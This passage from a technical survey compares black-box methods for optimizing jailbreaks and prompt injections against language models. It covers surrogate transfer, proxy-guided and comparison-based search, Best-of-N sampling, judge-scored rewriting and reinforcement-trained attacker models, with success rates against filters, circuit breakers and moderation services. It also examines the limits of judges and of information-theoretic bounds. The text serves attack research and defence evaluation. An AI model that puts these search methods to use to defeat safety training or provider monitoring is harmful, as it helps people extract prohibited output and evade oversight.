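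Triggers meant to produce an exact string are especially hard to transfer between models, which is one reason this zero is compatible with the high rates of 2023. A trigger that works mainly by pushing a model away from refusal may also work on any model with a similar refusal direction, but the wording of the response will differ between models.

The result of a transfer test also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose each trigger optimized on a surrogate has an independent 1% chance of working on the target. A tester who tries ten triggers has a 90% chance of seeing none work, while an attacker who tries 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. On a commercial service, an input filter or a hidden system prompt might also cause a failure, which would then be weak evidence about the model itself.

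Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale in their image study. They jailbroke every model they attacked directly, including models on which images optimized against other models had no effect.

### Searching on the surrogate and checking on the target

Proxy-guided search uses the surrogate, also called the proxy, to pick candidates and the target to judge them. Sitawarin and colleagues' PAL attack used Vicuna-7B as the proxy. One step runs as follows:

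1. Compute the gradient on the proxy, shortlist 256 tokens per position, and draw 128 candidate triggers, as in GCG.
2. Compute the proxy's loss on all 128 and keep the best 32.
3. Send these 32 to the target and work out their losses from the logprobs it returns.
4. Continue from the candidate with the lowest loss on the target.
5. Optionally, fine-tune the proxy on the target's replies.

Only the third stage costs queries. The search begins from a trigger already optimized on the proxy, so pure transfer supplies the starting point.

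A proxy can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. Suppose a searcher generates 8,192 random changes to a trigger, eight of which would lower the target's loss. If the searcher tests 32 of them at random on the target, the chance of including an improvement is about 3%. If a proxy instead picks the 32, and each of the eight improvements has an independent one-in-four chance of being picked, the proxy misses six of them on average, but the chance that it picks at least one is about 90%. The searcher can then identify the improvement by measuring the target's loss on all 32. In pure transfer, the searcher doesn't check the proxy's choices against the target, so its mistakes build up over hundreds of steps.

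PAL drew harmful replies from Llama-2-7B to 48% of 50 prohibited requests, compared with 26% for RAL, which sends random candidates. The table shows the effect of fine-tuning the proxy. The median number of queries is calculated over successful attacks only.

| Target | Fine-tuned proxy? | Harmful reply | Exact target opening | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | No | 48% | 38% | 7,700 |
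| Llama-2-7B | Yes | 42% | 36% | 11,000 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | No | 78% | 28% | 1,100 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | Yes | 84% | 18% | 1,200 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | No | 70% | 16% | 1,600 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | Yes | 74% | 12% | 3,700 |

With fine-tuning, the attack succeeded on two or three more requests out of 50 on the GPT models and three fewer on Llama-2. These differences could easily be due to chance. Fine-tuning also made the median successful attack slower on every target.

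Fine-tuning did bring the two models' losses closer together. Without it, the proxy's loss on the winning candidates tended to rise or level off as the target's loss fell. Because PAL did better than RAL, Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that the two losses still move together on randomly drawn candidates and diverge only among the winners. In these runs, the target's loss was lowest when the proxy's loss was about 0.75. Below that, the trigger seemed to overfit the proxy. Pure transfer may therefore select a worse trigger, because the searcher would normally keep the one with the lowest loss on the surrogate.

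At about the same time, Hayase and colleagues developed a similar attack called greedy coordinate query (GCQ, which appears as QCG in Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark). Their main version doesn't compute gradients, even on the proxy. At each step it takes the best trigger from a buffer of 128, makes 8,192 copies, each with one token changed at random, scores them all on the proxy, and sends the best 32 to the target. A candidate replaces the worst trigger in the buffer if its loss on the target is at least as low.

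The search also uses the buffer to decide when to stop scoring a candidate. Each token of the target reply can only add to the loss. If the worst trigger in the buffer has a loss of 9 and a new candidate has already reached 10 after two tokens, the remaining tokens can't bring it back below 9. Stopping early reduced costs by about 30%. Unlike PAL's shortcut, this rule never drops the better trigger, but it saves fewer queries.

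The proxy and the target can have different tokenizers. GCQ converts each candidate to plain text before scoring it, so each model processes the text with its own tokenizer.

Hayase and colleagues tested GCQ on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, trying to make it output 574 prohibited strings exactly. The proxy was the base version of Mistral 7B, which had no safety training. Because it rarely refuses, it is a poor surrogate for pure transfer, but it can still estimate which changes make a string more likely. The attack made the target model output 79.6% of the strings for at most ten cents each and 86% for at most twenty. About 90% of the triggers worked again when the researchers repeated the query.

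Much of this success came from the starting point. The search began from a trigger filled with copies of the target string, which alone produced 28% of the strings. When Hayase and colleagues started from random tokens instead, they succeeded on only two of 20 strings. The length of the trigger also mattered. With 20 tokens, the attack produced 97.9% of the strings that were no longer than the trigger. It failed on 39 longer strings, but produced all of them when the researchers doubled the trigger length and the budget.

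If the target returns a useful score, the search can work without a surrogate. OpenAI's moderation service, which labels text as harmful or harmless, returned a score for each category of harm. Hayase and colleagues used these scores as the loss instead of using a local model. After 2,000 requests, they had a 20-token trigger that got 99.2% of 554 new strings past the filter, though about a third of the full set had passed without any trigger.

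Both attacks on GPT-3.5 used logit bias to recover logprobs, a method that OpenAI blocked in March 2024. The steps that run locally still work, but ranking candidates on the target now requires another method, such as comparing the target's replies.

### Training a model to write triggers

GCG normally discards nearly every trigger it tests. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) uses the discarded triggers to train a language model to write new ones. According to the follow-up paper *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), the researchers ran GCG on open models and kept every candidate from every step, because many triggers with a fairly high loss still worked. They tested the candidates and filtered the replies with a separate model that scores harmfulness. They then trained the generator on pairs of a request and a successful trigger, with 200 triggers for each request. Given a new request, the generator can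 write many triggers without computing any gradient or loss.

Training a generator moves nearly all the computation to the beginning. A new GCG run needs hundreds of thousands of evaluations, while the trained generator only has to generate text. Trying a batch of triggers also helps when each has only a small chance of transferring. *AmpleGCG-Plus* reports that the original generator quickly found successful triggers for both open and closed models.

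But the generator still depends on transfer. It has learned what worked on the open models in its training data, and the procedure doesn't adapt it to a target that responds differently. If a whole batch fails, the searcher learns little about what to change.

### More open models, more surrogates

A provider can't withdraw other developers' open models that resemble its own, even if it stops returning logprobs. As developers release more and stronger open models, a searcher has a better chance of finding one close to a given target. Angell and colleagues also found that similarity and transfer were more closely linked among the larger models they tested (at least 14 billion parameters). Larger surrogates need more hardware, though, because the searcher has to run a backward pass through the whole model.

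It is less clear whether an open model with strong safety training makes a better surrogate. Ball and colleagues' result for Llama and Qwen suggests that it does, because a trigger that works on the more resistant model also tends to work on the weaker one. *Snare* (2026) compared triggers from three open models and found that those from Llama-3-8B transferred best to other architectures. However, Meade and colleagues got no consistent transfer from any of their preference-optimized models. Searches on a resistant surrogate may succeed less often but produce better triggers when they do, which would fit both sets of results.

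The risk is more direct for companies that build a product by fine-tuning a public model, because an attacker can download the original. *One Leak Away* (2025) used the original model's internal representations to predict which jailbreak prompts would work on a fine-tuned version that the predictor had not been trained on. For models derived from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the predictions were right about 75% of the time. The paper then used these predictions to guide the search for new prompts.

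A shared parent doesn't guarantee that triggers will transfer. *Snare* tested a defence that uses LoRA to fine-tune a small set of added weights. In all three model families, triggers optimized on the original models had high success rates on those models but a success rate of zero on the adapted versions. Hayase and colleagues warn, though, that a defence which only breaks transfer won't stop an attacker who can query the target during the search. Angell and colleagues recommend separate filters outside the model, since any safeguard trained into the weights may also be open to attack through a distilled surrogate.

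## Text-only access: turning replies into a search signal

In the Tuesday search, the target reply initially has a probability of one in a million. A token swap that doubles this probability raises the reply's logprob by 0.69, from −13.8 to −13.1. A service that reports the logprob of a chosen reply would show this increase in a single query. On a text-only service, the searcher would almost certainly still get an ordinary remark about the days of the week.

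The searcher could count how often "Tuesday is blue" turns up. If a reply has probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent replies is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in a million, the chance of seeing the target reply at least once reaches 95% only after about three million replies. Even then, seeing it once wouldn't show that the swap had helped. The searcher would need about nine million replies to each input for a 95% chance that the better one produces the target more often.

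Counting requires fewer replies as the goal becomes more common. If the swap had raised the probability from 1% to 2%, about 900 replies to each input would be enough. Text-only methods therefore need a signal that appears more often, so they either accept a much wider range of replies as successes or use a score that changes before the first success.

### Sampling varied inputs

Best-of-N jailbreaking accepts a wide range of replies and doesn't measure progress. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to a prohibited request, such as different capitals or scrambled letters, without using earlier replies to choose them. They sent each version to the target model, had a classifier check every reply, and stopped at the first success or after N versions.

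Trying up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 requests drew harmful replies to 89% of the requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. A single attempt with the unchanged request worked on Claude 0.6% of the time. The first 100 versions were enough for 50% of the requests on GPT-4o, at a cost of $9, and for 41% on Claude. A good starting text helped here too. With a long prefix of example conversations in front of each request, the success rate on Claude reached 74% after 274 versions instead of 6,000.

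Best-of-N would almost certainly fail on the Tuesday search. If every version left the target's probability at one in a million, 10,000 versions would have a 1% chance of producing it. The method needs a goal that many replies satisfy, and it benefits when some versions work much better than others. Suppose one version in 500 has a 30% chance of success and the rest have none. A searcher who repeats one of the other 499 will never succeed, but one who tries 10,000 fresh versions has a more than 99% chance of at least one success.

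Hughes and colleagues measured the benefit of varying the inputs by also resending unchanged requests. With 500 attempts per request, varied inputs worked between 3.5 and 22 times as often as repeats on the three models they highlight. But when sent again, the successful inputs drew a harmful reply only about 30% of the time, so a searcher who keeps the first success may have an input that worked by chance.

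Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates luck in the choice of version from luck in the reply. If a searcher tries $N$ versions of each request and samples $M$ replies to each version, the expected success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N,M)=\Big\langle 1-\big[\langle(1-p_{b,a})^M\rangle_a\big]^N\Big\rangle_b$$

Here $p_{b,a}$ is the chance that one reply to version $a$ of request $b$ succeeds, and the angle brackets are averages over versions and over requests. For a fixed total number of replies, taking one reply per version is never worse on average, because a failed reply makes it more likely that the version is a bad one. In the example above, 1,000 versions with one reply each succeed 45% of the time, and 200 versions with five replies each succeed 28% of the time. Biroli nevertheless finds that several replies per version can save computation, which is possible if another reply to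 the same input takes less computation than a reply to a new one.

Testers want to predict from a small sample what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law, $-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$, to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate on text after 10,000. Their average error was 4.4 percentage points. Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and found that the exponent drifts as $N$ grows, so a fitted power law eventually becomes inaccurate. He used a five-parameter alternative to extrapolate from at most 100 versions to 10,000. He made most of the versions by adding noise to the embeddings, which a text-only searcher can't do, but a test with changed characters supported the same structure.

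Either forecast depends on what counts as an attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a best-of-N figure is meaningful only if the N attempts differ. If the input is fixed and the target always gives the same reply to it, 1,000 attempts produce the same result as one.

### Scoring replies with a judge

A judge model that gives partial credit for near misses, such as a reply that mentions Tuesday but no colour, can guide random token swaps or genetic search.

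This works only if the score rises before the search succeeds, and judges of prohibited replies often give every refusal the same score. Under StrongREJECT, a published set of scoring instructions, the judge decides whether the reply is a refusal ($r$ is 1 if it is and 0 if not) and rates how specific and how convincing it is ($s$ and $c$, each from 1 to 5). Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the combined score as

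$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A reply rated 3 and 4 scores 0.625, but every refusal scores zero, even a hesitant one. If a search starts with only refusals, the scores can't guide it until one input avoids refusal by chance. A hand-written template can provide that first success.

The score is also noisy, because the target writes a different reply each time. Suppose an improved trigger raises the average score by 0.05, while the scores of individual replies have a standard deviation of 0.3. The searcher then needs nearly 200 replies to each trigger for a 95% chance of ranking the two correctly. An optimizer that takes one reply per candidate and keeps the highest score will often keep a trigger that scored well by chance.

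A third problem is that the judge can be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models and compared ways of judging the replies. One attack translated each request into less widely used languages. It had the highest success rate of the eight, 96.0%, when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but the lowest, 2.7%, when the language model Qwen3-30B judged the replies using the StrongREJECT instructions. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English. A search guided by the refusal-phrase check could have settled on inputs that produce translations.

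(Nguyen and colleagues note that a disagreement between judges doesn't establish which one is mistaken. To find out, someone has to label the individual replies independently.)

A long search also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of harmless replies has a 99% chance of passing at least one of 512. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 unchanged requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times. The model complied with all 50 according to the refusal-phrase test, but with half according to the Qwen3 judge's scores. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Hughes and colleagues had expected this problem and checked by hand every reply that their classifier flagged.

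### Letting a language model rewrite the input

Reducing a reply to a single score discards most of the information in it. If the target answers "Tuesday is laundry day", a person can tell that the opening is right and only the colour is missing. A second language model can use the same information to propose a trigger that asks for a colour.

In PAIR, by Chao and colleagues, an attacker model receives the goal, the previous input, the target's reply and the judge's score, and writes a new input. PAIR is designed to succeed within about twenty queries. TAP, by Mehrotra and colleagues, explores several rewrites of each input and drops the least promising ones. Both methods produce fluent text, unlike most token searches.

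In both methods, the judge influences every rewrite as well as the final verdict, so its mistakes can misdirect the whole search. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, PAIR's success rate averaged 91% when measured by the refusal-phrase test and 21% when measured by the Qwen3 judge's scores, although a Qwen3 model had also judged the intermediate attempts. These runs were short, with at most nine replies per request.

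The attacker model also has to be able to produce a strategy that works, without refusing to write it. Its weights don't change, so it learns about the target only from what fits in the current conversation. If its usual strategies all fail, it may keep producing variations of them.

Developers use the same loop to improve prompts for ordinary tasks. OPRO gives a language model a list of earlier prompts with their accuracy on test questions and asks for a better one. GEPA also has the model read what went wrong, and it keeps several prompts, each the best on different questions. When the questions have known answers, an answer key replaces the judge, which removes most of the doubt about the score.

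Even with a reliable score, rewriting from failures can make a prompt worse. In *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*, Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025) moved prompts they had optimized for GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4o. On questions about a table of penguins, the old prompt scored 95.8% on GPT-4o before any changes and 92.3% after 15 rounds of rewriting based on wrong answers. The corrections had overwritten instructions that were already working, because an optimizer given only failures has no evidence of what to keep.

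Davari and colleagues added a second kind of feedback, in which a language model reads the right answers and lists the instructions that seem to have produced them. They also sampled several critiques at each step and merged them, since a single critique can be poor. With both changes, the penguin prompt reached 98.0%. Across five tasks, final accuracy was 2.6 to 12.2 percentage points higher than with rewriting from failures alone.

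Both additions have limits. When the starting prompt was weak, protecting its instructions from the first round onward gave worse results than waiting three or four rounds. Merging more critiques helped up to about six, but beyond that the summaries became too general to act on. This kind of search also takes many calls. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, the runs that used only failures made between 2,700 and 11,300 calls on average, depending on the task.

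### Training the attacker

Instead of leaving the attacker model's weights fixed, a searcher can train it on the judge's scores. Let $A_\theta(x)$ be the probability that an attacker with weights $\theta$ writes the input $x$, and let $H(x)$ be the average score of the target's replies to it. Reinforcement learning relies on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[H(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[H(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log A_\theta(x)\big]$$

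where the averages are over inputs that the attacker writes. The left side is the direction in which to change the attacker's weights so that its inputs score higher. The right side contains a gradient of the attacker's own logprob, which the searcher can compute. From the target it needs only the score. The searcher can therefore use gradients to train the attacker even though the target returns nothing but text.

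The identity also implies that if every input in a batch scores zero, the estimated gradient is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that batch. An attacker that starts with no successes may therefore never improve.

Jailbreak-R1, by Guo and colleagues, trains its attacker with reinforcement learning and needs new replies from the target throughout training. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues described a method that makes more use of each reply, Indirect Harm Optimization (IHO), in *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need* (June 2026). An October revision, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), renames the method Indirect Harmfulness Optimization and adds a test on a commercial service.

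IHO's attacker is a diffusion model, the same kind of model that supplies candidates in Greedy Coordinate Diffusion, and it writes prompts of 32 tokens. In each cycle, it writes many prompts for a set of requests, the target replies, and a judge scores the replies. The method then pairs prompts for the same request, one that scored well ($x^+$) and one that scored badly ($x^-$), and trains the attacker to prefer the first. This is preference optimization, and the loss for one pair is

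$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{A_\theta(x^+)}{A_0(x^+)}-\log\frac{A_\theta(x^-)}{A_0(x^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $A_0$ is the attacker before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how closely the attacker stays to its original behaviour. At the start both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the good prompt and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.626. The attacker can train on the same pairs several times without further queries. The next cycle starts with the improved attacker, which may succeed on requests that the previous one could not.

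Limbach and colleagues trained IHO on 60 requests and tested it on 40 others, with 512 attempts per request for every method. A reply counted as a success if its StrongREJECT score was above 0.8. Circuit breakers are a form of safety training that disrupts the internal representations behind harmful replies. The filter is a separate model that checks both prompts and replies.

| Target | GCG (uses gradients) | Best-of-N | PAIR | Jailbreak-R1 | IHO's attacker before training | IHO |
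|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | 60% | 85% | 88% | 68% | 97% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60% | 72% | 40% | 68% | 50% | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 0% | 12% | 12% | 17% | 25% | 72% |
| The same, with a filter | Does not apply | 7% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 57% |

Several older methods came fairly close to IHO on the two ordinary models, and Jailbreak-R1 did slightly better than IHO against Qwen2.5-7B on the 60 training requests. The gap was much larger on the defended models. GCG failed on every request against circuit breakers even though it had the target's weights, while some text-only attacks succeeded. GCG optimized the probability of a fixed opening, whereas IHO learned from scores of complete replies.

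Because IHO trained on the same judge that measured its success, one of the researchers checked the scores by labelling a sample of the flagged replies without knowing which attack had produced them. By these labels, the automated judge had overstated success rates by as much as 213%. IHO's estimated success rates also fell, most of all against circuit breakers, but they stayed well above those of the other attacks compared.

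The correction may still be too small because it assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If half of all flagged replies are truly harmful and a request has five flagged replies, the formula gives a 97% chance that at least one is harmful. But a judge that wrongly flags one reply to a request may wrongly flag the other four for the same reason.

Limbach and colleagues tested a commercial service, GLM-5.3-Flash, whose provider adds its own filter. They had considered OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during early experiments, even though they had a grant of research access for such tests. An attacker trained on GLM itself succeeded on 85.0% of the requests within 128 attempts each, according to the judge, compared with 22.5% for Jailbreak-R1. An attacker trained only on the open model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 92.5%. The researchers suggest that training on the weaker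 model worked well because more of the early prompts succeeded, which gave the attacker more to learn from.

Attackers trained on weak models did poorly against much stronger ones, and those trained on strong models were somewhat less successful against weak ones. When an attacker almost never succeeds against the target, it has little to learn from. Training first on a somewhat similar but weaker model can help it get started, but training on a very different model can't replace training on the target.

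### Asking the target to compare two inputs

The judge and the attacker are extra models whose assessments may not match the target's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues removed them from the search and prompted the target itself to identify which inputs were getting closer to the goal.

Asking the model for a rating didn't produce a usable search signal. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that accepts images and whose logits they could read. They used the logits to guide a search that gradually altered a picture of a dog, and at each step they also asked the model to rate its confidence on a numerical scale. The ratings were nearly all 0, 5 or 95. A search can't follow small improvements if the rating stays at 95 for many steps and then drops to 5.

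Comparisons gave a much better signal. In each round, the method changes a random block of tokens in the trigger, shows the target the old and new versions, and prompts it to choose the one closer to the goal. If the target chooses the new version, the search continues from that version. In the Tuesday search, one trigger might contain "table" and the other "sky". The method would need only the target's choice between them, not its probability of writing "Tuesday is blue".

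Zhang and colleagues checked the choices against Qwen's logits. The model often rejected changes that would have helped, but it wrongly accepted changes only when the two inputs were nearly equal. The method depends on these wrongly accepted changes doing little harm. Suppose 10% of random changes help, and the model accepts 40% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 changes, the search accepts 40 good ones and 45 bad ones. If each good change lowers the loss by 0.5 and each bad one raises it by 0.1, the loss falls by 15.5. If each bad change raised it by 0.5 instead, the loss would rise by 2.5.

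### Results on prompt injection and jailbreaks

Zhang and colleagues first tried to make models follow instructions hidden in a document, such as an order to send an email while summarizing a report. The search added a trigger to the hidden instruction. A test counted as a success only if the model carried out the instruction, so the result didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

| Target | Before the search | Search with logprobs | Search by comparison |
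|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42.1% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6% | Not available | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | Not available | 62.5% |

Hiding the logprobs would have made almost no difference to this attack on GPT-4o. With only 56 test cases, the gap between 75.0% and 76.8% is a single case, and each figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The rise from 23.2% is far too large to be chance. The rates for different models are harder to compare, because Zhang and colleagues adapted the wording of the hidden instructions to the target and gave two of the models extra defensive instructions.

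Zhang and colleagues tested jailbreaks on 50 prohibited requests, with up to 200 queries for each. Search by comparison succeeded on every request against four of the six targets: two Llama 3.1 models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Against GPT-4.1 mini it succeeded on 98%, while a search with logprobs succeeded on only 56%. They suggest that optimizing directly for an affirmative opening triggered this model's defences, while a request to compare two texts looked harmless. Against Claude Sonnet 4 the rate was 40%, although their text describes near-perfect success on all models.

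These searches began from templates that Andriushchenko and colleagues had written by hand for particular models. On GPT-4 Turbo, the template alone worked on 54% of the requests. The average search against GPT-4.1 mini took only 4.9 queries, so some of the success may come from the template and from trying a few random variations, as in Best-of-N, rather than from gradual improvement. Starting from random tokens instead of a template lowered the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 100% to 78% and raised the average number of queries from 12.5 to 27.9, but it made almost no difference on Llama-3.1-70B.

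### Results on images

In the image tests, logprobs usually helped much more. Zhang and colleagues tried to make models misidentify 57 photographs, using at most 1,000 queries per photograph and limiting how far each pixel could change. They also tested a hybrid that starts the search from a picture already optimized on surrogates, which were three open image encoders from the CLIP family. The table shows some of the targets.

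| Target | Comparison alone | Logprobs alone | Surrogate's picture alone | Surrogate's picture, then comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 93.0% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 82.5% | 75.5% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 28.1% | 10.5% | 63.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 87.7% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | Not available | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | Not available | 31.6% | 64.9% |

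The hybrid helped most on Claude Opus 4, where it doubled the success rate of the surrogate's picture. Pure transfer worked much worse on the Claude models than on OpenAI's, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that OpenAI's image encoder resembles CLIP. Comparisons let the search correct the surrogates' errors. On GPT-5 mini, the hybrid also raised the success rate from 70.1% to 79.0% when success required one particular wrong answer. Comparisons never achieved this harder goal on the Qwen and Llama models.

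The smallest Qwen model always chose the first picture, even after the researchers swapped the order, so its answers contained no information about the pictures and could not guide the search. The 72-billion-parameter version gave useful answers, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to this kind of search.

Their results support this only in part. Success rose with size among the Qwen models, but the two Llama models' results differed by one photograph. GPT-5 mini resisted the comparison search better than GPT-4o mini, and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks far better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A more capable model may give better comparisons, which helps the search, but it may also have stronger safety training, which hinders it. All the commercial models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the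 success rates may not apply to current services.

A target model can also refuse to compare. GPT-4o mini consistently refused in the jailbreak tests, which left the search without a signal, but it answered the comparisons for prompt injection and images. Zhang and colleagues recommend training models to refuse comparisons that could guide an attack, and watching for long runs of similar queries. But people often have good reasons to ask which of two texts or pictures fits a description better, so a model that refused all such questions would be less useful.

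Refusing to compare doesn't remove every signal. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies et al., 2026) reports that automated search has also succeeded with one-bit feedback, where each query reveals only whether a filter flagged the input.

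## What a provider gains by hiding outputs

A provider that returns less information forces someone optimizing an input to send more queries. Each query costs money, takes time, and gives the provider another chance to notice the search and close the account. This is the main security argument for returning only text. The argument holds even if attacks remain possible, as long as most attackers give up or get caught.

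The risk of getting caught usually deters attackers more than the cost of queries. At the fees that Sitawarin and colleagues paid to attack GPT-3.5-Turbo, 250,000 queries would have cost less than $15. But a provider that monitors its traffic can easily spot a customer who sends that many nearly identical requests.

### The vulnerable inputs remain

Hiding information about a weakness doesn't remove the weakness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed this for image classifiers. It examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference that were supposed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they made gradients useless to an attacker, and the paper describes ways to get around this kind of protection.

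The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways a defence can obfuscate gradients. It can include a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding every pixel value before classification. It can change the image or the network at random, so that the gradient differs each time. Or it can pass the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient becomes tiny or enormous. None of these removes the altered images that fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the rounding, for example, can leave it out when computing the gradient and still find such images.

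A defence may be obfuscating gradients if gradient-free attacks succeed where gradient-based attacks fail, a warning sign described in *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020). The tests of circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B fit this pattern, although GCG's fixed target opening could also explain its failure there. Researchers often check a defence for five such signs, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the five don't cover every case, so a defence that passes may still depend on obfuscation.

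The attackers in the 2018 tests had the classifiers and could repair the gradient, but a customer of a closed language model that returns only text can't compute one at all. Hiding outputs therefore does make the search harder. But the vulnerable inputs are still there. Hayase and colleagues found some on GPT-3.5 without its gradients, and a better search method or a closer surrogate can suddenly make them easier to find.

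### Measuring how much each output helps

In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) used a theorem and experiments to estimate how much harder the search becomes when a provider hides outputs. They attacked seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks aimed to jailbreak the model, extract a hidden system prompt, or recover articles the model had been trained to forget. For each task, they compared four levels of disclosure: the answer alone, the answer with logits, the answer with the model's reasoning, and all three together. Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries.

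With only the answer, attacks needed about a thousand queries. Logits reduced this to about a hundred, and visible reasoning to a few dozen.

To explain these differences, Kaneko and Baldwin use mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $T$ be what the searcher wants to know and $Z$ what the service returns. Their mutual information in bits is

$$I(Z;T)=\sum_{z,t}p(z,t)\log_2\frac{p(z,t)}{p(z)\,p(t)}$$

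This is how much seeing $Z$ reduces the searcher's uncertainty about $T$, on average. Suppose the searcher wants to know whether a hidden system prompt mentions Tuesday, and thinks yes and no are equally likely. A reply that is always right provides 1 bit, one that is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits, and one unrelated to the system prompt provides none.

Kaneko and Baldwin claim that a searcher who accepts an error probability of $\varepsilon$ needs at least

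$$N \geq \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

queries, where $I$ is the most information that one query can reveal about $T$. If this were right, a provider could estimate how much each output reveals and calculate how many queries even the best possible attack would need.

### Testing the claimed minimum

The bound fails in the simplest case. If every reply shows with certainty whether the system prompt mentions Tuesday, $I$ is 1 bit and the searcher needs one query, but for an error probability of 0.01 the formula gives a minimum of $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 queries.

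The mistake is in the last part of the proof. It starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates the chance of a wrong guess to the uncertainty that remains. For a property with two equally likely values, the inequality gives

$$h(\varepsilon) \geq 1 - NI, \qquad h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

where $h$ is called the binary entropy. Rearranging gives a valid bound:

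$$N \geq \frac{1-h(\varepsilon)}{I}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $h$ is about 0.08, so the searcher needs at least $0.92/I$ queries. Kaneko and Baldwin argue that the remaining uncertainty is less than $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ and conclude that $NI$ must be at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. This doesn't follow, because putting their upper limit into Fano's inequality shows only that $NI$ is greater than $1-\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, which is about −5.6 here and so rules out nothing.

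The claim still fails when replies are noisy. The table covers three cases in which the searcher repeats a yes-or-no question, the errors are independent, and the searcher takes the majority answer. The tolerated error probability is again 0.01.

| Share of replies that are right | Bits per reply | Claimed minimum | Minimum from Fano's inequality | Replies that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
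| 90% | 0.53 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| 55% | 0.0072 | 920 | 128 | About 540 |

In every row, the searcher can succeed with fewer replies than the claimed minimum. In the noisy cases, the valid bound is well below the number of replies a majority vote needs. The claimed formula comes within a factor of two of that number in the last row, so it may be a reasonable rule of thumb when each reply reveals very little. Even there, a searcher can save queries by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Stopping when one answer leads by 23 replies takes about 225 replies on average, a quarter of the claimed minimum.

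Kaneko and Baldwin kept the faulty step in the version they published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, and no corrected version seems to have appeared since. *Spore* (2026), which presents a method for extracting private data from language models, repeats the bound without correcting it.

Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a bound for a searcher who wants a whole hidden string. If all $K$ possible strings are equally likely, this bound is valid:

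$$N \geq \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K-1}{I}$$

For a random six-digit code, with an error probability of 0.01 and half a bit per query, the formula gives a minimum of 38 queries. It doesn't directly apply to Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments either, because a system prompt is much more predictable than a random code and they counted a close match as a success.

### Learning a secret and finding an input

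Even a correct bound of this kind would be hard to apply to jailbreaks, because it concerns learning a fact that the model's replies gradually reveal. In the Tuesday search, the searcher can tell from a single reply whether an attempt produced "Tuesday is blue", but after a failure still doesn't know which trigger to try next.

Suppose exactly one of a million possible triggers works. If each reply reveals only whether the tested trigger worked, the search takes about 500,000 queries on average. If each reply also revealed which half of the remaining triggers contained the working one, 20 queries would be enough, because each reply would give the searcher information about triggers they hadn't tried yet.

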